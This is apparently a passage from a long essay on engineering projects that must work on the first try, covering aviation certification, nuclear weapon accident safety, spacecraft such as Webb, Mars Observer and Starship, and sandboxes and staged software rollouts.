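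Critics say aviation regulators wait for people to die before making rules. A collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956 and prompted research into equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. Congress did not require airlines to install it until 1987, after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82. Regulators have to justify the cost of a rule, and deaths make its benefits easier to prove. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that as flying becomes safer, there are fewer accidents to learn from, and it recommends studying ordinary flights as well.

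Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the Aloha accident to argue that some accidents may be impossible to prevent with the knowledge available beforehand. Engineers' tests and theories depend on assumptions, and sometimes only an aircraft's failure reveals that a reasonable assumption was wrong.

Certification standards are meant to prevent the first accident. On large airliners, a system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from past experience. Serious accidents once happened about once per million hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so each could happen at most once per billion hours without raising the total.

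Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, so engineers calculate it from the reliability of the parts and their judgment of how each failure would affect the aircraft. Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS quickly, so it did not rate that failure as catastrophic, which allowed the program to depend on a single sensor. The Comet had faced a similar standard under British rules, which required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote", and its designers believed they had met it.

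## Nuclear weapons: safety designed before the first accident

Boeing corrected the 737 MAX after two crashes showed what was wrong with it. Designers of nuclear weapons could not plan to learn that way. The accidental explosion of one hydrogen bomb could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and a government might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In his history, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, he notes that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. The history also includes many crashes and fires that engineers could study because none ended in a nuclear explosion.

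### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. If so, the first test would have been a critical try, an attempt whose failure prevents any further attempt. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, as later saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running such a risk. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took his worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who soon concluded that it could not happen.

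Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. It compares the rate at which fusing nuclei add energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which nuclei react whenever they touch, every reaction releases a large amount of energy, and all of that energy stays where it is released.

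Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They came closest at about 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb, but the losses were still 1.6 times the gains. A small pocket of air at that temperature would also cool before the reaction could spread. By the report's figures, a sphere of air would need a radius of about 57 meters to avoid this, and heating it would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

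The three physicists still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and little of it rested on experiment. In 1979 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out the danger for the air and the oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains.

The calculation was convincing because all its assumptions overstated the danger. Designers could be badly wrong when they tried to predict exactly what a bomb would do. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to release 6 megatons, assuming that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it released 15. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the designers could find and correct the mistake.

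### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Until the late 1950s, American crews inserted a bomb's nuclear core only shortly before use, so a crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. Newer weapons had the core permanently sealed inside, which made them ready sooner but left only switches and similar devices to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Many of the switches had a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft. The crew was supposed to send that voltage, but a loose wire could also supply it.

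On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One broke apart on impact. The other came down by parachute, and the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. In a secret memo eight years later, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. On other flights, short circuits or human error had left such switches in the armed position.

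Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb safer in this accident. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that the Air Force was due to install it from a kit but had not yet done so. The military later withdrew bombs of this type until they had been modified. Stevens, who led much of Sandia's safety work, knew of no procedure for checking that such corrections were installed on time.

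In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Searchers did not recover another bomb from the sea until April, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. A committee under Teller then recommended better plutonium detectors, devices for locating lost weapons, and an urgent study of a mechanical safety feature.

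On January 21, 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosive in its four bombs detonated and contaminated the ice with plutonium. The Air Force had already cut back its round-the-clock flights of armed bombers after Palomares, partly because missiles had made the flights less necessary. It ended them the day after the Thule crash, which removed this source of accidents regardless of how safe the bombs were.

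### How small a chance is small enough?

Weaver describes an early Department of Defense study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the annual probability of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. The atomic bomb limit would allow about an 8% chance of an explosion each decade.

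By the late 1960s, agencies could not agree on what such figures meant. Some figures included the chance that an accident would happen, and it was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or the whole stockpile. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, issued limits that specified what to count. The Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved in August 2026, has the same limits, as does *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in an official Department of Defense handbook.

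| Situation | Highest permitted chance | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and handling | 1 in a billion of a nuclear explosion | Over each weapon's lifetime |
| Crash, fire, lightning or other accident | 1 in a million of a nuclear explosion | For each weapon in each accident |
| Conventional explosive detonates from one point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | For each such detonation |

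The limits for normal conditions and accidents apply until the weapon receives the signals that enable it. If 5,000 weapons each just met the lifetime limit, the chance of any exploding in normal conditions would be about 1 in 200,000. If 100 weapons went through accidents, the accident limit would allow about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear explosion. The accident limit applies once a crash has happened, so designers cannot meet it by assuming that crashes will be rare.

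The last row defines one-point safety. To produce a full nuclear explosion, the conventional explosive has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. A bullet or a fire is likely to set off the explosive at a single point, which squeezes the core unevenly. A one-point-safe weapon then releases almost no nuclear energy, though it may still scatter plutonium, as at Palomares. The Department of Energy requires weapons to meet this limit without relying on any safety device.

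Stevens describes a dispute in 1967 and 1968 over the meaning of one-point safety. If a detonation began at one particular spot on a weapon, the chance of a nuclear yield was about 1 in 1,000. An accident was unlikely to set off the explosive at exactly that spot, and if that chance was also 1 in 1,000, the combined chance was 1 in a million. The wording that followed in 1968 ruled out this calculation by requiring the limit to hold wherever the detonation begins.

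### Strong links and weak links

Sandia set up a weapon safety department in 1968. Too few accidents had happened to show that a weapon was safe, so its engineers studied how parts behave in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and made new electrical connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers kept a room of burned boards to show managers and visiting officials. Within two years they had a new approach they called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

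The safety design begins by isolating the parts that can set off the explosive inside a barrier, so that lightning or stray current from a damaged aircraft cannot reach them.

The barrier needs an entrance for genuine signals, and a switch called a strong link controls it. The strong link lets energy through only after it receives a unique signal, a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. A 24-pulse pattern, for example, is one of about 17 million possibilities. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. The weapon does not store the correct pattern, so a person has to send it. A second strong link usually requires a different pattern, which the weapon produces only when its sensors detect the expected flight path. According to *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, the signal must be highly unlikely to arise by chance, even in accidents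 that designers cannot define precisely.

A hot enough fire will destroy the barrier and the strong links. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to explode and that fails under milder conditions. Suppose the barrier and strong links survive up to 1,000°C and the weak link fails at 300°C. As a fire heats them all, the weapon loses the ability to explode long before stray energy can get through. Ideally, the weak link sits beside the strong link, so that the same heat reaches both.

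The military adopted this system slowly. In 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it, only half of American weapons had it. Changing the older weapons was expensive. Officers had also long worried that an extra safety switch might stop a weapon from working in war.

### When multiplying probabilities fails

Designers often can't show by testing that a single device fails only once in a million accidents, so they combine several. If two devices each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A third such independent device would make the chance that all fail one in a billion.

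But suppose one accident in 10,000 is so violent that it defeats every layer at once. If *c* is the chance of this shared failure and *p* is each layer's chance of failing separately, the chance that two layers fail is approximately

*P* = *c* + *p*²

With *c* = 1/10,000 and *p* = 1/1,000, *P* is about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the permitted risk. A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce *P* to about 1 in 10,000.

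The Goldsboro bomb probably had this problem. If each of its four mechanisms had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, three or more would fail together in about four accidents in a million, so a shared cause is much more likely. Some safety devices of the time sensed acceleration or air pressure, and a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft can go through much the same changes as one dropped on purpose.

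Sandia National Laboratories calls for safety layers that don't share a cause of failure, and for safety assessors whose funding and managers are separate from the designers'. For work on weapons in its own custody, the Department of Energy requires two independent safeguards against every credible route to an accidental explosion. A senior official must approve any exception.

People can also remove a layer deliberately. One version of the B61 bomb had strong links, but the old F-4 aircraft that carried it for NATO could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal as late as possible before takeoff. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bombs, so the bombs stood on alert without one of their two safety features.

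### Did the military learn from its accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the organizations in charge of nuclear weapons had often hidden or misread such lessons. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in complicated ways and people have little time to intervene. Sagan found many close calls in the records of American nuclear forces. People had reason to hide mistakes they might be blamed for, and secrecy kept one unit from learning what had happened in another. Commanders could also count near misses as successes.

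Thule is one of his main examples. The B-52 had been watching the base's missile-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the aircraft's crew could tell commanders whether the Soviet Union had attacked. If the aircraft had crashed into the base, it could have silenced both the radar and the crew, and commanders might have inferred an attack. The flights, which the Air Force had added to prevent false alarms, could therefore have caused one.

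Stevens records an episode at Sandia that partly fits Sagan's argument. Around the end of 1967, an engineer named Tom Brumleve complained in a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far fewer people worked on safety than on reliability. Sandia recalled the memo, fearing it would damage the laboratory's standing, and kept one copy on file. But managers also acted on his concerns, and the safety department that developed strong and weak links began work the following year.

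Sagan's main opponents were researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied "high-reliability organizations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations had fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. Carrier crews train constantly and check one another's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, which had described how a few organizations achieve unusual reliability with great effort and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents.

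The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion fits both views. None of the 32 nuclear weapon accidents that the United States has acknowledged between 1950 and 1980 caused a nuclear explosion, but by the rule of three, that record rules out only a risk above about 9% per accident. Carrier crews can also learn from small errors because they land aircraft many times a day. Bomber crews lacked that advantage, since people who guard nuclear weapons almost never see the failure they are there to prevent. Sagan's evidence is therefore more persuasive for nuclear weapons, and it strengthens the case for devices that stay safe even when people make mistakes.

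### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September 1992. Engineers now simulate how weapons would respond to accidents, and check the simulations with physical tests of parts and whole systems. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes one such test, in which Sandia used rockets to drive a truck carrying mock weapons into a barrier. The results will help engineers simulate many other crashes. Technicians also regularly examine weapons from the stockpile, and each year the heads of the weapons laboratories advise the government whether it needs to resume explosive testing.

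Engineers can test strong links and weak links without a nuclear explosion by burning, crushing and electrifying them separately. One-point safety is harder to demonstrate because it depends on what happens inside the core. The laboratories rely on computer models to assess it, and can compare those models with data from more than 1,000 past American tests. The models are less certain for designs that differ greatly from those tested.

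Knowledge can also disappear when nobody uses it. American laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s and began work on an updated warhead, the W76-1, in the mid-2000s. Weaver reports that the warhead's engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices because much of the experience had been lost.

In late 2025, President Trump called the long pause in testing into question by ordering the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy does this work and already tests weapons in many ways, so it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. The energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban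 treaty*, reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that Russia and China denied Trump's accusation that they were already testing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bars all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It has never come into force. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 179 ratifications, none by the United States, Russia or China. The largest nuclear powers have instead observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since the 1990s, which Kommersant describes as now in doubt.

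On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a kind of muffled nuclear test that China is alleged to conduct in secret (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

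Resuming explosive tests could give American engineers new data for their models, but other countries would probably gain more. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expected other nuclear powers to follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. China, for example, has carried out only 45 tests.

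## Spaceflight: machines that must work the first time

Technicians can return a faulty nuclear weapon to the workshop, but engineers can seldom repair a spacecraft's hardware after launch. The best-known exception is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its main mirror had the wrong shape, and in 1993 astronauts installed optics that corrected the error. They could reach Hubble because it orbits only a few hundred miles up. The James Webb Space Telescope is about a million miles away, farther than any astronaut has traveled.

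A spacecraft is often the only one of its kind, so a fault cannot show up in another one first. Ground tests cannot fully make up for this. On Earth, engineers can shake a spacecraft, chill it or put it in a vacuum, but they cannot keep it weightless for months.

A space agency can survive losing a spacecraft and learn from it, but for the mission itself, any step that can't be repeated is a critical try. This is why writers on advanced AI sometimes use space missions as analogies.

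### Getting it right before launch

Engineers leave margins, so that a part can bear more than the load they expect. They add redundancy, so that a second part can take over if the first fails. They test parts separately and then together, and use computer simulations for conditions that no laboratory can create. Reviewers from outside the project look for mistakes its own staff missed. After launch, engineers can still change the software, which cannot repair a broken part but may let them work around it.

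Margins and spare parts add weight, and tests take time and money, so every project has to choose among them. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) criticized the designers of the lost American Mars probe for giving up redundancy in the propulsion system to save a few pounds.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb was too large to fit in a rocket, so it launched folded on December 25, 2021, and opened over the next two weeks. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, by Kalia, Evans and colleagues, counts 344 single points of failure, meaning items whose failure alone would probably have ended the $10 billion mission. NASA's *Stress Tests* counts 295 in the unfolding alone. Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) quotes NASA official Thomas Zurbuchen as saying that Webb had three times as many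 single points of failure as a Mars landing.

Designers gave the Webb telescope's mirror assembly some redundancy but could not do the same for its sunshield, five thin sheets the size of a tennis court. During launch, 107 pins held the folded sheets in place. To release each pin, an electric current freed a nut and a spring pushed the pin out. All 107 had to work. Webb had 178 release devices of this general type.

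The supplier's original reliability estimate used no data from tests or earlier flights. Kalia and colleagues describe how engineers replaced it by estimating, for each step in making a device, how often workers introduced a defect and how often inspectors missed it. If a step goes wrong once in 100 times, and two later, independent inspections each miss one defect in ten, the defect stays in one device in 10,000. With five such steps, the device has a reliability of 0.9995.

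The engineers' actual estimates ranged from 0.9994 to 0.9996. If the 178 devices failed independently, there was a 7% to 10% chance that at least one would fail. By the rule of three, proving a reliability of 0.9995 by testing alone would have taken about 6,000 firings without a failure.

No vacuum chamber could hold the entire unfolded Webb observatory and reproduce both the heat on its sunny side and the cold on the other. NASA therefore tested it in two halves and relied on software to combine the results. One half, the telescope and its instruments, spent about 100 days in a cold chamber in Houston in 2017.

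The tests also found faults. A vibration test in 2016 produced a loud crack. Nothing had broken, but engineers added dampers to protect the structure during launch. A later test that imitated the noise of a launch shook bolts off the sunshield. A release device failed in late 2019, and its maker redesigned it.

People introduced some of the faults in the Webb telescope. Workers damaged propulsion valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and faulty wiring sent too much voltage into other parts. Human errors added about $600 million to the cost and 18 months to the schedule. Spaceflight Now's *Webb’s launch delayed to 2021 at an extra cost* reports that in 2018 an independent review board led by Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive, attributed the latest delay to human errors, hidden defects, inexperience, optimism and the telescope's complexity. NASA moved the launch to March 2021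 and raised the estimated total cost to $9.66 billion (NASA, 2018).

In *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Young (2018) told Congress that NASA needed to carry out all 32 of the board's recommendations to give Webb its best chance of success. Staff at the launch site checked about 600 points on the telescope.

All 178 devices worked. That result alone shows only that such devices probably fail less than 1.7% of the time, a limit more than thirty times the engineers' estimate. It is better evidence for the whole approach, since tests and inspections had caught several faults that could have ended the mission. But few projects could afford that approach. Young supported finishing Webb, but SpaceNews reports that he thought it had "too many inventions, too much risk, and was a step too far".

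### Mars Observer

On August 21, 1993, Mars Observer was three days from entering orbit around Mars. Its computer switched off the radio transmitter, as planned, and began to pressurize the fuel tanks. The transmitter should have come back on after 14 minutes, but nobody heard from the spacecraft again.

The investigation board had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure, so it listed 59 possible causes and eliminated those that did not fit. It ruled out random failures, because the spacecraft had flown for eleven months without serious trouble. Even if a random failure had been certain to happen during the flight, the chance that it would happen in the 14 minutes when the spacecraft failed was about 1 in 35,000.

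The board thought the most probable cause was a leak. Mars Observer carried a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact, and one supply of helium pushed both toward the engines. Two valves in a row, from different manufacturers, were meant to stop the oxidizer from flowing back into the shared pipes. Over eleven months, a little oxidizer may have seeped through both valves and condensed in cold tubing. When the helium began to flow, it would have swept that oxidizer into the fuel line, where the fuel and oxidizer would have burned and burst the pipe. Escaping helium would then have set the spacecraft spinning.

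Tests after the loss made this plausible. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, found that one or two grams of oxidizer could have passed through the valves even if neither was faulty. Simulations indicated that a fifth of a gram could weaken the tubing within a thousandth of a second if it mixed completely with the fuel. But most laboratory attempts to mix the two liquids in similar tubing produced no surge in pressure, and the board called its explanation supported but not proven.

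The valves had worked on satellites in Earth orbit, where they did not have to be leakproof for long periods. The board called misplaced trust in such a record a "heritage trap". The second valve added little protection, because both were exposed to the same cold and the same long wait.

AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* notes that the original plan was to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. Waiting until Mars protected the tanks from a slow helium leak that might overpressurize them, but it gave the oxidizer eleven months to seep through. At a steady rate, only about 1.5% as much oxidizer would have leaked in five days.

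Switching off the transmitter was another precaution that backfired. Engineers had not tested the radio's amplifier tubes against the shock of opening the valves, and feared it might damage them. With the radio on, they might have detected the problem early, and would very likely have learned its cause.

JPL's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) recommends that future projects compare the conditions an inherited design has already survived with those it will face. NASA could apply the lesson because it had other missions to fly. Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997, carried copies of most of the instruments lost with Mars Observer.

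### Viking 1

Engineers can correct some faults by radio after launch. When the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting in 1997, engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate on Earth and sent a correction. On five occasions when Mars Observer lost track of its orientation, its software put it into a protective mode and controllers recovered it.

A correction can also do damage. Viking Lander 1 reached Mars in July 1976 with a planned life of 90 days and was still working six years later. By then one of its two radio receivers had failed. The other could receive signals only through a dish antenna that a program in the lander's computer kept pointed at Earth.

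The lander's batteries were also wearing out, so engineers wrote new instructions for charging them. Mudgway (1983) reports in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that when the engineers sent the instructions on November 19, 1982, the new data went into the part of the computer's memory that held the antenna's pointing data. The dish turned away from Earth, and engineers could send a correction only through that dish.

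Engineers had programmed a backup ten months earlier, in case the remaining receiver failed. If the lander received nothing from Earth for about two months, it would transmit automatically. But it would use the same dish, so the overwritten data disabled the backup too.

Engineers used an old simulator to work out where the dish was now pointing. They calculated that a powerful enough transmitter could reach the lander even at the edges of the antenna's reception, with a signal 10 to 25 times as strong as needed. By February 1983 they were sending 30 commands every 20 minutes. They received no reply, perhaps because the lander's batteries had run down or its computer had stopped, and the mission ended in March. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reports a plan to listen in May for the automatic signal, but nobody heard from the lander again.

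Checking which memory was already in use would have prevented the error. A software company can try an update on a few machines first, but there was only one working Viking lander. Many spacecraft have a timer that switches to other receivers or antennas if no command arrives for a set period. The timer helps only if an update cannot overwrite it and the spacecraft has another receiver or antenna.

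Mars Global Surveyor had a similar end in 2006, after working four times as long as planned. SpaceNews reports that an internal review traced its loss to errors involving computer memory and commands from the ground that led to battery failure.

### How often first attempts work

The record of new rockets and Mars landings gives a rough idea of how often engineers succeed at difficult first attempts. The last column in this table shows the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with the results.

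| Attempts | Period | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First orbital launch attempts by American start-ups | 2006–2025 | 1 of 8 | 0.3%–53% |
| First flights of new rockets by established American, European and Japanese makers | 2022–2024 | 4 of 6 | 22%–96% |
| Mars landings, all countries | 1971–2021 | 10 of 16 | 35%–85% |
| Mars landings by NASA | 1976–2021 | 9 of 10 | 55%–99.7% |

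Among the start-ups, only Blue Origin reached orbit on its first attempt, with its New Glenn rocket in 2025. The two failures among the established makers were Japan's H3 and SpaceX's Starship. The Mars figures cover landers that reached the atmosphere but exclude two small impact probes. The Soviet Mars 3 counts as a failure because it stopped transmitting within about two minutes of landing.

These rates depend partly on how much each builder chose to spend before flying. Most of the start-ups built small, fairly cheap rockets and expected to try again. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets and reached orbit with the fourth in 2008. The first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron counts as a failure, but safety officers ended it because of a problem with ground equipment, not the rocket.

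NASA's record of landing on Mars is more relevant to projects that must not fail, but most of its landings were not first attempts. Its first attempt, Viking 1, succeeded. Of the first attempts by the Soviet, American, European and Chinese programs, two succeeded. Later teams could also study earlier failures. After the Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, engineers corrected flaws in a lander of similar design, which became Phoenix and landed safely in 2008.

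The figures suggest that careful engineers can often make a new machine work the first time when they understand the physics and can test most of its parts. But the figures don't show how likely a whole civilization is to succeed when it has only one attempt, because every builder in the table worked in a world where somebody could try again.

### Starship and the choice to lose prototypes

SpaceX develops Starship, a very large reusable rocket, by flying uncrewed prototypes and accepting that it will lose many of them. Starship has two parts, a booster and an upper stage called the ship. On the first eleven flights, from April 2023 to October 2025, SpaceX lost six ships before the planned end of the flight. The other five came down under control in the Indian Ocean.

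Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on September 28, 2026, but an engine had shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). On November 13, SpaceX launched the 15th flight and hoped to catch both the booster and the ship with mechanical arms on the launch tower. Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) reports that the booster headed for the sea instead because of safety concerns. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that the booster exploded. The ship released 26 satellites, and the tower caught it the next day after a 22.5-hour flight, the first catch of a ship, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

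This method can work better than careful design when prototypes are cheap enough. Suppose a company has $1 billion. It can spend it all on one carefully built rocket with a 90% chance of success, or build up to ten prototypes at $100 million each, with a 30% chance for each. The chance that at least one of the ten works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, even if the company learns nothing from its failures. If it does learn from them, it would usually succeed sooner.

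The same plan would work badly for a Mars probe. Good launch opportunities come about every 26 months, so the tenth attempt would be almost twenty years after the first. With a crew, the plan would be unacceptable, because the company would lose two or three prototypes on average before its first success. If each carried four people, about nine would die.

SpaceX can tolerate losing Starships because nobody is aboard, it can build another quickly, and instruments send back data until the vehicle fails. It also limits what a failure can damage. SpaceX kept the early flights just short of orbit so that a ship that lost control would fall into the ocean instead of circling the Earth. The route back from orbit to Texas crosses land, and on the 15th flight SpaceX would let the ship return only if the systems it needed for reentry and landing were working properly.

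These limits have not always protected other people. In January and March 2025, ships broke up over the Caribbean, and airliners diverted to avoid the debris. As with Shavell's underinsured owners, a company's willingness to lose its own rockets does not show that the public should accept the risk.

### Flights with people aboard

NASA put two astronauts on the Space Shuttle's first orbital flight, in 1981, instead of flying it without a crew first. Near the end of the shuttle program, NASA analysts estimated that each of the first nine flights had about a 1 in 9 chance of disaster. If they were right, the chance that all nine would return safely was about 35%. Managers thought the risk was far smaller when the flights took place.

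NASA began its return to the Moon in 2022 with Artemis I, which sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. The capsule came back safely, but its heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places. Gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. Earlier ground tests had not revealed the problem because they heated the material more intensely than the flight did, which let the gas escape. De Havilland's engineers had been misled in much the same way by the Comet cabin they overloaded.

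Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in 2026. NASA kept the kind of heat shield that had been damaged on Artemis I but changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the damage. A rocket on top of the capsule could have pulled the crew away from a failing launcher. The crew first spent about a day in a high Earth orbit, where they could still get home fairly quickly while testing the life-support system, which Artemis I had not carried in full. They then followed a path on which gravity would bring them back even if the main engine failed.

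NASA also chose Starship as a lunar lander, and its contract requires SpaceX to land one on the Moon without a crew before astronauts use it.

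## Sandboxes, staged rollout and fault injection: making failures small on purpose

SpaceX planned its early Starship flights as safe-to-fail experiments, which are trials whose worst likely failure is small and recoverable. People who run such trials can fail often without serious loss, and they can learn from each failure.

In the region with a thousand workshops, for example, an owner could have tested a new boiler in an empty field at twice its working pressure. If it burst, the owner would have lost one boiler and learned of the fault in a day. But a boiler that passed might still burst years later from corrosion, which a one-day test cannot show.

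### Isolated test environments

A sandbox is an isolated test environment. Programmers usually start with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, and save a copy of its initial state. They fill it with invented data and cut it off from real customers and payments. Then they run the new program, feed it ordinary and absurd inputs, and record what it does. If the program wipes the disk, they delete the virtual machine and start again from the saved copy, so they can repeat the same failure hundreds of times a day.

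The boundary around a sandbox is also software, and it can have faults. In 2015 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike found one in the simulated floppy-disk drive that several kinds of virtual machine included, although hardly anyone still used floppy disks. The faulty code was about eleven years old, and a program inside the virtual machine could exploit it to take over the real computer.

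Invented customers also behave differently from real ones. Developers eventually have to try a product on real people, and the law may restrict this in industries such as banking and medicine.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, without some of the usual rules. The company and the regulator agree on a plan that limits how long the trial lasts and often how many customers take part. Britain's financial regulator started the first one in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

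Studies of the British sandbox disagree about how much it helps the companies that take part. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) found that after companies entered, they raised about 15% more capital, their probability of raising any rose by 50%, and they were more likely to survive. Hellmann and colleagues found that participants did better than similar companies outside the sandbox, but no better than they had before entering. This suggests that the regulator admitted companies that were already stronger, though the samples were small (46 participants in one comparison and 38 in another). After a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised more money.

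These results concern investment. They do not show whether sandboxes caught dangerous products early or protected customers, which is what matters for correcting errors.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers how a regulator should set the limits of a sandbox when developers know more about a product's dangers than the regulator does. It supports a cap on use that the regulator adjusts only when its own belief about the product's safety changes. A developer's confidence or a competitor's progress would not justify raising the cap. A small trial can justify only a modest increase. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 customers with no serious harm rules out only harm rates above about 0.3%.

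The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI systems. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to August 2, 2027. The new law also allows the EU's AI Office to run a sandbox for some systems. Taking part is voluntary. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to other people.

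Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports that only Spain had a sandbox operating in August 2025. That sandbox took in 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines that December. Marcelin also warns that countries may give their sandboxes unequal resources, and companies could then choose the least strict one.

### How a staged rollout works

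A company with software on ten million machines can release an update in stages, starting with a small group, often called the canary, to catch faults before they reach the rest. The group should include every important kind of machine, because a fault that affects only old laptops will not appear on new ones.

The company compares the updated machines with similar ones still running the old version. Comparing them with their own performance last week could mislead, since crashes also vary with the day and the amount of use. A monitoring program halts the rollout if the updated machines do worse by more than a margin that engineers chose in advance, so that nobody in a hurry can explain away a bad result. After a halt, the engineers put the old version back. If no fault appears for long enough, they update a larger group and repeat the comparison.

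If a fault affects a share *r* of machines, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* machines is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a first group of 10,000.

| Share of machines the fault affects | Chance that it appears among 10,000 | Machines affected if all 10 million update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
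| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |

The common faults, which would do the most damage, are almost certain to appear in the first group. The rarest one will probably get through, but it would affect only 100 machines in total. This is acceptable for an ordinary crash, but not if each failure could kill someone.

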